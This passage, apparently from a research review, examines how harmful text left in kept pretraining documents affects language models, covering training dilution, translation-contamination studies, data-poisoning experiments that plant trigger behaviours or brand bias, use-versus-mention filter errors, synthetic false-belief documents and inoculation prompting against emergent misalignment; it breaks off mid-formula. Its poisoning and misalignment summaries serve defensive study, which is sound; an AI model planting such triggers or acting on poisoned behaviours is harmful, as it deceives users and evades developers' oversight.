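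The toxic text did no clear harm to general knowledge. In a separate comparison of models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All of these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a gain of 1.6 points is weak evidence that training on 4chan text improves knowledge of academic subjects.

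These experiments are only indirect evidence about mixed documents. Li and colleagues added an entire toxic source, and Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents that scored as toxic. Neither team compared a model trained on an article containing an abusive quotation with one trained on the same article without the quotation. Such an article contains far less abuse than a forum thread, so it might add very little to what a model learns about toxicity. It might also add more per token if, like the historian's essay, it explains what is wrong with the quotation. The results also shouldn't be applied to dangerous knowledge, because a developer who wants a model to recognise insults can accept that it learns some, whereas a weapons filter is meant to keep the model from learning the material.

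### When the loss is cheap

When a harmless document is dropped, the loss is the difference between what the model would have learned from it and what it learns from its replacement. This difference may be close to zero if a developer has more good text than it can train on. That is a serious argument for document filtering, and the results from Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* support it. Rathi and Radford, who favour filtering by token, acknowledge that the harmless tokens a document filter removes matter particularly when data are limited.

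In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five common quality filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, often repeating the same text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without any. But among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually beat all the others. With enough training, these larger models even benefited from additional web pages whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled.

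The filters in this study removed about half of the text or more and didn't target harm, so the study doesn't show that a harm filter which removes 5% noticeably hurts the model. But it does show that text which looks worthless can still help once a model has learned what it can from the rest. For the web as a whole, that point is still far off. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token collection would start to beat training on a filtered version at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest pretraining run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is the bottleneck.

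But text of one kind can be scarce even when text overall is plentiful. A developer with trillions of tokens may have few good pages on harmless virology, or in African American English. If a filter drops half of those pages, the developer can easily replace the tokens, but mostly with other kinds of text. This would explain why the filters used by Shilov and colleagues and by Glarou and Jaggi did not hurt performance on general text but did hurt it on subjects close to the one they removed.

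A developer could find out which situation it is in by training two models that never see the harmful passages. The first would train on the harmless remainder of each dropped document, and the second on the same number of tokens of other text. If both do equally well on general text and on harmless questions from the neighbouring subjects, little was lost by dropping the documents. If the second model falls behind only on the neighbouring subjects, the developer has plenty of text in general but too little on those subjects. Repeating the comparison with a small, fixed collection and no replacement text would show how much the loss matters when all text is scarce. Chen and colleagues always replaced what they removed. Glarou and Jaggi tested the neighbouring subject separately but didn't restore the harmless remainder while holding the loss of medical knowledge constant. Rathi and Radford's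 comparison of token and document filters comes closest to this test.

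## What a model learns from harmful passages in documents that are kept

The harmful passages in the mixed-content documents that a filter keeps are usually a tiny share of all the training text. Sometimes they hardly affect the model, but their share alone is a poor guide to their effect, because models have measurably learned from text that made up less than a thousandth of their training data.

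### How much a harmful token counts

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, according to the gradient of the loss. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The training algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Because the loss is an average over tokens, its gradient is too:

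$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t = (1-h)\,\bar g_{\text{clean}} + h\,\bar g_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on token $t$, $h$ is the share of tokens that are harmful, and the two barred terms are the average gradients of the harmless and the harmful tokens. When $h$ is small, the harmful tokens contribute little to each step, an effect called training dilution.

Suppose a collection has a trillion tokens, 0.1% of them are in mixed documents, and 5% of the text in those documents is harmful. The mixed documents then hold a billion tokens, of which 50 million are harmful, or one in every 20,000 tokens in the collection. A single training step on a batch of 4 million tokens would include about 200 of these harmful tokens, little more than one paragraph. But 50 million tokens is as much text as about 400 novels. In *Deep Ignorance*, retraining on only six times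 as much text brought back some of the missing knowledge, though nearly all of that text was on the unwanted topics.

The text around a harmful paragraph can dilute the document's harmfulness score, but it doesn't change how much the paragraph counts in training, because the loss is averaged over the whole batch and not within each document.

How much the model learns from them also depends on the size and direction of the gradients. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on the harmful tokens changes by approximately:

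$$\Delta L_{\text{harm}} \approx -\eta\left[(1-h)\,\bar g_{\text{harm}}\cdot\bar g_{\text{clean}} + h\,\lVert\bar g_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2\right]$$

The term with the dot product is what the model learns about harmful text from harmless text. It can be large, since predicting a paragraph about a toxic agent mostly takes grammar and ordinary chemistry, which the model would still learn if the paragraph were filtered out. The other term is what the model learns from the harmful tokens themselves, and the factor $h$ makes it tiny at each step. But for a detail that appears only in the harmful tokens, the dot product is close to zero. Training on harmless text then neither helps the model learn the detail nor works against it, so the tiny steps can add up over the 250,000 batches in a trillion tokens.

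The dot product can also be negative, in which case training on harmless text makes the model forget what it learned from harmful passages. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) placed translated text at the beginning of a model's pretraining. The model learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once this text ran out. Harmful passages in mixed documents are scattered throughout training, so the model would keep seeing new ones but would also have time to forget in between.

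The size of a token's gradient depends on how unexpected the token is. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token. This factor is 0.01 for a token predicted with 99% confidence and 0.99 for one given a 1% chance. Other things equal, an unexpected technical detail therefore produces a gradient about a hundred times as large as a predictable word does. The same is true of an unexpected surname or a typing error, so the effect isn't specific to harmful text. The factor also shrinks as the model learns the detail, so each repetition teaches less than the one before.

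Rarity does hinder learning in one part of the model, the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent tokens. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs about once in 120 million with one that makes up almost 1% of the text. Under its assumptions, the rare token's embedding accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth as much gradient signal. The Adam optimiser can make up for part of this because it takes relatively larger steps for parameters whose recent gradients were small.

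### French phrases in an English dataset

OpenAI's GPT-2 provided one of the earliest signs that a model can learn from what a filter leaves behind. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on 8 million web documents after deliberately removing non-English pages. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or 0.025%. The French included phrases quoted on English pages, often with a translation next to them. On one page, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers "parfum".

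GPT-2 could nevertheless translate a little. It scored 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. At the time, the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its counterpart from a word list. Radford and colleagues attributed its better score into English to the model's strong English.

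Other English models showed the same pattern as GPT-2. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that common English datasets contain hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens, even when these are less than 1% of the text. The more text in a language a model had seen, the better it did in that language. This is only a correlation, but later experiments removed the foreign text and measured the difference.

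Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of Google's PaLM. They found that 1.4% of its documents, or fragments of documents, mixed English with another language, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. They then trained smaller models with and without the examples that contained translations, which were 0.5% of the total, replacing the removed examples with other bilingual text. Removing the translations lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU when translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

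The larger model apparently needed the explicit examples less because it could learn more from weaker evidence. When Briakou and colleagues replaced all the non-English text they could detect with English, the small model scored 1.1 and the large one still scored 17.3. They suggest that the large model learned from foreign text that the language detector had missed and from similarities between languages written in the Latin alphabet. If the same is true of harmful text, whatever a filter leaves behind would teach a large model more than a small one, and tests on small models would overstate how well the filter works.

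The kind of leftover text also matters. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed every document in more than one language, about 2% of the total, and sorted them by type. Of these, about 14% were parallel documents, which have the same content in both languages. Another 72% were code-switching documents, which mix languages without translating and include articles with foreign quotations or terms. The team trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on the full data, on the data without mixed-language documents, and on the data with only one of the two kinds put back. The table shows the models' BLEU scores.

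| Direction | All documents | None in mixed languages | Parallel put back | Code-switching put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

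Parallel documents made up only about 0.3% of the data but restored almost all of the lost translation ability. Code-switching documents were five times as numerous and restored much less. Shao and colleagues call the contribution of code-switching documents minimal, which is true for German but too strong for Spanish, where these documents recovered more than half of the loss in translation into English. Removing mixed-language documents hardly affected other abilities, such as reasoning in each language.

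An article with a foreign quotation is the closest counterpart here to a document with a stray harmful passage, and it belongs to the weaker kind. The foreign phrases in GPT-2's training data were a better source than most because many came with translations.

### Which tokens in a document matter

Some tokens in a document affect a model more than others. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how much an extra copy of a training passage would raise the probability of a particular answer, then divided that estimate among the passage's tokens. One passage that helped a model name the first US president was about George Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations. Its influence was often strongest at the token just before "George", where the model has to predict the name.

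These estimates can locate the relevant part of a passage, but they are less reliable for single tokens. The gradient at one token also reflects the text before and after it, so removing the token with the most estimated influence may not have the largest effect. Passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the question.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was uneven between passages too. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. But even the top passages had little effect individually. For the eight questions they plotted, no single passage would have multiplied the probability of the full answer by more than about 2.7, and few came close. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages. Cutting one harmful paragraph from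 one article would therefore rarely make a measurable difference.

Yu and colleagues tested whether such methods can find the documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible. In one test, a method that scored documents using all of their tokens found 1% of the responsible documents. When it used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens and corrected for the factor $1-p$, it found all of them. The other tokens had outweighed the few that carried the evidence, much as harmless passages outweigh a harmful one in a filter's mean score. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses. A behaviour's gradient was recognisable at the few tokens concerned but not in the gradient of the whole response.

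Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test for hazardous knowledge in *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, 85% of which came from a collection of hazardous text that accompanies the WMDP test. They estimated how much each token had helped the model answer the biology questions by tracing the token's effects through the whole fine-tuning run. Then they repeated the run without the 10% of tokens that had helped most. The model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

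A rise of 0.062 means that the model gave the right answers about 6% less probability, which is a small effect in absolute terms. The comparison with random removal is more informative, because it shows that a model can lose a random tenth of a mostly hazardous text with almost no effect on what it learns. A filter therefore has to remove the right tokens, and one with inaccurate labels would presumably do less than this one. Quirke and colleagues also chose the tokens by their effect on the same questions they later used to measure the result, an advantage that a developer filtering a pretraining collection doesn't have.

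The experiment provides little evidence about training dilution, because the model trained on mostly hazardous text in a short, separate run, whereas the harmful tokens in mixed documents would be one in many thousands.

### Small doses in poisoning research

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change a model's behaviour, is closer to this situation. In these studies the researchers plant the text themselves, so they know exactly how much there is.

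Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried to plant four behaviours in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the data, three of the four were still measurable after further training had turned the models into chatbots. The simplest, producing gibberish in response to a certain phrase, persisted even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. The attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed at 0.1%. The phrase changed the models' responses, but even before safety training they didn't reliably write coherent harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues think this behaviour takes more examples to learn.

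The number of planted documents seems to matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on between 6 and 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed to plant a behaviour stayed almost the same, although their share of the data was about 40 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. This fits the formula for a single step, because a larger dataset lowers $h$ but adds steps, and the total number of harmful tokens stays the same.

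In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted reader comments averaging 37.5 words in saved copies of ordinary web pages, not live websites. This in effect turned the pages into mixed documents. The researchers then ran them through the filters used for Olmo 3, an open model.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
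|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Check for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2% when the pages had their original comments. The filters removed most of these pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to what the attacker wrote. They score the document as a whole, and a short comment under a good article hardly changes the score. These filters screen for poor quality, not harm, so a harm classifier might do better, provided that the rest of the page didn't dilute the comment's score.

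To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues planted a chosen amount of text instead of using the pages that had passed the filters. The planted texts favoured one company over a competitor, such as one carmaker over another. Without them, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured that company in 52.5% of test comparisons. This rose to 63.7% with 0.001% planted text and 71.2% with 0.01%. Raising the share to 0.1% had almost no further effect.

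Larger models seemed more susceptible to the same share of planted text, but they also trained on more text overall. A model with 65 million parameters shifted by 9.5 percentage points at a share of 0.01%, and one with 709 million shifted by 11.1 points at 0.001%. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. The effects were similar although the shares differed by a factor of ten, which agrees with what Souly and colleagues found.

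Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions removed most of the effect. In the largest model, it reduced the shift at the lowest dose from 11.2 points to 2.3. Leftover harmful text may therefore be less of a concern for a developer deploying a chatbot than for one releasing the pretrained model.

### Repeated claims and stray passages

Harmful passages in ordinary mixed documents come from unrelated authors, deal with different subjects and sometimes contradict each other, whereas an attacker plants many texts that all push toward the same result. Graf and colleagues used only 40 texts for each pair of companies. The texts were about 50 tokens each, so even at the lowest dose the model with 709 million parameters was trained on each one around 140 times.

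If the gradients from 10,000 tokens point in the same direction, their sum is 10,000 times as large as the gradient from one token. If they point in unrelated directions, the sum is only about 100 times as large, because it grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Each of these unrelated gradients can still teach its own detail, but no detail gets more than a few of them.

Several of the results above support this distinction. Models learned far more from consistent translations than from the more numerous documents that only mixed languages. Zhang and colleagues' models did not learn to answer harmful requests from a hundred million tokens of varied harmful conversations, but they did learn to produce gibberish from a million tokens of one simple pattern. Poisoning research therefore doesn't show that any 0.001% of harmful text will noticeably change a model. Varied harmful passages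 left in the data may still matter, though, because the Spanish results and Briakou and colleagues' larger model show that models can learn something from scattered, unsystematic evidence.

Whether the 50 million harmful tokens in the earlier example pose a serious risk depends on how often they repeat the same content. At 150 tokens each, they would make about 333,000 passages. Spread evenly over 10,000 narrow subjects, that is 33 passages per subject, and many of those would leave out the details that matter. But if websites had copied one set of instructions from each other until it made up 1% of the passages, the model would train on those instructions more than 3,000 times. According to Graf and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Nobody has established a comparable number for dangerous knowledge, and it may well be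 higher, but 3,000 copies of the same instructions are too many to assume that dilution makes them harmless.

Removing duplicate pages won't necessarily catch such copies, because the pages around them can be completely different. A developer could search for passages that recur across the documents it has kept and check those for harmful content first. This would work less well for abuse than for copied instructions, because people who insult a group tend to repeat the same few words and accusations without copying each other's sentences. Their passages could still influence a model in similar ways, even though no two match.

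## Harmful material quoted in criticism or analysis

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who complains that bananas are expensive uses the word "bananas", while someone who points out that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole claims. A propagandist uses the claims in a leaflet to persuade people, while a historian who reprints the leaflet to show that its statistics were invented only mentions those claims.

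A quotation like this differs from a stray harmful passage, such as the dangerous paragraph in the chemistry article, because the surrounding text is about it. Dropping the historian's whole essay also removes the analysis, which is hard to replace because few other pages will discuss the same leaflet. Keeping the whole essay trains the model to predict the leaflet word for word. If the developer removes only the quotation, the model may learn that the historian objects to a statistic without learning which one. Selective loss leaves the quotation visible without training the model to predict it. This avoids some of the problem, but a filter still has to find the quotation.

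The developer could keep the essay if the historian's criticism made the leaflet harmless as training text and the filter recognised the essay as criticism.

### Whether filters recognise a mention

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on counterspeech, meaning posts that oppose other people's hateful or false posts. The test data paired harmful statements with replies to them. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation.

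One task was to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4, which made the fewest errors overall of the three OpenAI models in this test, mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. The other task was to decide whether the text itself was hateful or misinformative, which is closer to what a data filter does. The table shows some of the results.

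| Classifier | Looking for | Replies wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxigen HateBERT | Hate speech | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | Hate speech | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa fake news | Misinformation | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misinformation | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 10.2% | 8.0% |

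HateBERT flagged the replies about as often as the hateful statements, so it was useless for telling them apart. The fake-news classifier flagged nearly everything. GPT-4 did much better, and its remaining errors were more common when it mistook mention for use. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of those replies, but only 4.5% of the others.

Tone and subject also affected the results. The classifiers made fewer mistakes when a reply to misinformation used strong words such as "fake" or "lies", which suggests they would do worse on scholarly analysis in a measured tone. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies to hatred of Jews and about 1% of the replies to hatred of women. Quotation marks also seemed to increase errors. GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the replies to misinformation that contained them and 9.8% of those that didn't. However, few replies contained any. Only seven replies to hate speech did,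 and GPT-4 wrongly flagged two of them.

Gligorić and colleagues then defined use and mention in GPT-4's prompt, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. The share of replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of harmful statements it caught also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation.

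GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may not need the explanation. But developers often filter with a small classifier, which has to learn the distinction from examples that a larger model has labelled.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by intent into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page, such as a news report on a violent attack or a study of conspiracy theories, discusses a harmful subject without promoting it. They gave GPT-4o these definitions in a prompt and had it label a million pages from each of three collections.

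| Collection | Toxic, all kinds | Topical, all kinds | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

C4 and FineWeb, which had already been partly filtered, contain roughly ten times as many topical pages on hate and violence as toxic ones. If a filter caught all of these toxic pages and wrongly flagged only a tenth of the topical ones, which is close to GPT-4's error rate on replies to hate speech, it would still remove about as many topical pages as toxic ones.

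These shares are rough because the prompt mislabels some pages. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, its precision was 87% and its recall 79% for toxic pages overall, but only 73% and 61% for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of the pages labelled with the prompt. Its F1 was 0.85 for toxic pages overall and 0.91 for sexual content, but 0.51 for hate and violence. GPT-4o had also labelled the test pages, so these scores measure how closely HarmFormer matches the prompt's labels, including the wrong ones.

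Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that report what one party said or did to another without endorsing it, so the small classifier was weakest where a filter must distinguish mentioning harmful material from endorsing it. HarmFormer also processes only 1,024 tokens at a time, about half the length of the historian's essay, so its input might include the leaflet but not the rebuttal. Splitting documents into passages before scoring them makes this more likely.

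But critical texts can be toxic in their own right. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied replies in 104 hate forums on Reddit. Counterspeech scored on average 88% higher for toxicity on Perspective API than replies that were neither counterspeech nor hate speech. The researchers suspected that the classifier was reacting to quotations, so they deleted block quotes, replaced common slurs with "person" and scored the replies again, but the average hardly changed.

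Most of the rudeness therefore seems to have been in the critics' own words. The check would have missed quotations without special formatting, which are common in casual writing. In the pairs used by Gligorić and colleagues, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged only 3.4 words. Even so, withholding the block quotes from these forum threads would leave most of the measured toxicity, and flagging the replies as toxic isn't necessarily a mistake.

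### What a model learns from text marked as bad

When a model trains on a historian's essay that quotes a leaflet and introduces it as propaganda, it becomes more likely to produce the leaflet's words after similar introductions. The loss has no term for whether the historian approves of those words. Because the model uses the same parameters in other contexts, training may make the words more likely there too.

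Pretrained models learn something about the difference between discussing harm and promoting it. Mendu and colleagues gave six models the openings of passages from web pages to continue. The models produced toxic text after about 76% of the toxic openings, 12% of the topical ones (which discuss harm without promoting it) and 10% of the safe ones. A model trained on a lot of analysis will usually continue an analysis with more analysis. But this result doesn't show what the model learned from the quotations in the analysis it was trained on.

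In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this with computer code. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several kinds of text about security flaws, each mixed with clean code. He then asked for code that could plausibly contain these flaws, including database queries and login checks, and counted how often the output was vulnerable.

| Training text | Vulnerable output | Output with the warning format |
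|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings not to use it | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect references, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The model trained on code with warnings produced vulnerable code almost as often as the one trained on the same kind of code without them. Enkhbayar found no statistically significant difference between the two and concluded that the warnings gave essentially no protection.

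The experiment is too small to support so strong a conclusion. All the rates of vulnerable output are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. The rates of 83.3% without the warnings and 76.7% with them would then be 25 and 23 outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14, so they could still have a useful but incomplete protective effect. But the increase from 5 vulnerable outputs without fine-tuning to 23 with the warnings is much too large to be chance, so the warnings didn't stop the model from learning to write vulnerable code. The increase from 5 to 10 after training on prose could be chance.

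Every output of the model trained with warnings also repeated the warning format. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign that the model had learned a fixed pattern without understanding it. That is plausible, but the two models still behaved differently, since one presented vulnerable code as normal and the other labelled it as code not to use. A programmer would see the label, although an automated system that runs the code would not benefit from it.

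To explain the result, Enkhbayar looked at the internal activity of a different model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature associated with code execution was strongly active whether or not the vulnerable code came with a warning, and only weakly active for secure code. He infers that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. But the vulnerable code was present in both cases, so we would expect some shared activity even from a model that understood the warning perfectly.

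This evidence comes from one author, who fine-tuned two small models on one kind of content. During pretraining, a model also sees many examples of what people do after a warning, which might teach it to take warnings into account. For practical skills, though, the result is a good reason for caution, because a manual that prints a dangerous procedure in order to condemn it still contains the whole procedure.

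### Framing that works and framing that doesn't

Unlike a security flaw, which is a pattern to copy, a leaflet makes claims that are true or false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments with false claims. The researchers generated 40,000 documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that an American drug regulator had approved a treatment unanimously, and fine-tuned models on these documents and ordinary web pages. They had developed the method on a model with 70 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as Enkhbayar's.

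In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, a longer notice also identified the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in wildly implausible claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were false. They either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway.

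Telling the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a false claim as true. When they tested it without the instruction, it no longer treated the claim as true. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was also partly effective. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, which didn't change what it treated as true outside that role.

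These documents are a harder test of framing than the historian's essay because they have only a short notice before text that argues for the false claim throughout, while most of the essay argues against the leaflet. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training on falsehoods that come with both a negative label and a correction. The results with notices suggest that most of any benefit would have to come from the correction.

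Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that an instruction can change what a model learns. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general, for instance by promoting anti-human views. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out during testing. This almost eliminated the general bad behaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code.

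Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model less. This fits the factor $1-p$ in the gradient, which is small for tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability. They suggest this also explains why insecure code causes less general misalignment in an educational context, as Betley and colleagues found earlier. However, some prompts, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the general misbehaviour after training.

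Framing may therefore protect a model's dispositions without removing a skill. A critical context is a poor reason to keep dangerous instructions if the developer wants to prevent the model from learning how to carry them out, but it may be a good reason to keep the document if the aim is to prevent bad dispositions. The evidence for the second point is less direct, because the instructions that worked told the model to produce the bad material, whereas a historian's introduction condemns it.

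A model can also learn to trust one source more than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people who appeared under made-up names. Separate statements linked each name to a person, and each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers to the questions, and statements with the other never did.

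The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, without any questions. The model made more use of the statements that began with the reliable string. Nothing in the new data trained it to do this, so it must have learned from the earlier data how reliable each string was. The effect was small and the data were artificial, but critical framing could work this way in pretraining. If phrases like "the leaflet falsely claimed" regularly accompany claims that other pages contradict, a model might learn to make less use of what follows them.

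Ordinary negation gave weaker protection. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not". The model relied more on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements when asked who a made-up name referred to, but not when asked about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in.

Models are much more sensitive to framing when harmful text is in the prompt than when they are trained on it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports that the same harmful answers caused misaligned responses 30 to 32 percentage points more often when they appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers than when they appeared as documents written by someone else. So a developer can't judge the effect of training on a quotation by checking whether the criticism around it changes a finished model's responses.

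The experiments in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) changed only the prompt. Models that interpret a disclaimer correctly can still learn the claim it disclaims.

### Keeping the criticism

A developer can also rewrite a document so that it discusses the harmful material without reproducing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into educational text, aiming to make every sentence safe on its own. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

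The model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of the requests. A model pretrained on only the safest pages complied with 43.8%, perhaps because it had never learned to deal with harmful subjects. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. This suggests that text about harmful subjects can make a model safer, and that dropping it loses this benefit. The result doesn't show that the original quotations are harmless, because the rewriting was meant to remove them.

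Rewriting can also lose facts. One of the original pages describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the opening of the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture "from a long time ago", with no mention of the town or the year. A historian's essay would lose much of its value if rewriting removed such details from its evidence.

Some evidence from real pretraining data suggests that refutations of false claims are worth keeping. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examines 12 disputed medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, the researchers estimated how many documents in several collections supported it and how many opposed it, then asked models about it. In two of the models, endorsement of the claims was more closely related to the share of документs that supported them, among those that took a side, than to the number of supporting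 documents.

This is only a correlation across a dozen claims, and people may write more refutations of claims that are easier to refute. But if the share matters, a filter that mistakes mention for use could do harm even if it removes most of the false documents. In Dolma, one of the collections, about 46,000 documents, or 31% of those that took a side, supported the claim about vaccines and autism, so about 102,000 opposed it. The table applies Gligorić and colleagues' error rates for misinformation to these documents. Those rates come from short posts, so the result is only an illustration.

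| Filter | Supporting documents left | Opposing documents left | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46,000 | 102,000 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 3,700 | 92,000 | 4% |
| RoBERTa fake news | 2,300 | 2,100 | 53% |

Filtering with GPT-4 would wrongly remove about 10,000 refutations but still greatly improve the balance between refuting and supporting documents. The fake-news classifier would remove even more of the false documents, but most of the documents left would support the claim. A few thousand documents may be enough to affect a model's answers. Only about 330 documents in Dolma supported the claim that magnet therapy works for arthritis, but they were 66% of those that supported or disputed it, and none of the three models with open training data generated a denial.

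## Acting on passages inside a document that is kept

Once a filter has located a harmful passage, the developer can do more than keep or drop the whole document. The developer can cut the passage out, replace its tokens with placeholders (token removal), or leave it visible without training the model to predict it (loss masking). The developer can also penalise the model for predicting the passage, put a special marker in front of it, or rewrite it.

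| Treatment | What the model sees | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | The text before and after the passage, joined together | The rest of the document |
| Token removal | Placeholders where the passage was | The rest of the document |
| Loss masking | The whole document | The rest of the document |
| Penalty | The whole document | The rest of the document, while avoiding the passage |
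| Marking | The whole document, with a marker before the passage | The whole document, usually without the marker |
| Rewriting | The document with a new version of the passage | The document with the new version |

### The loss with a harm label

Suppose a classifier gives every token a label $l_t$, which is 1 if the token belongs to a harmful passage and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the token at position $t$, based on the tokens before it. The loss is then:

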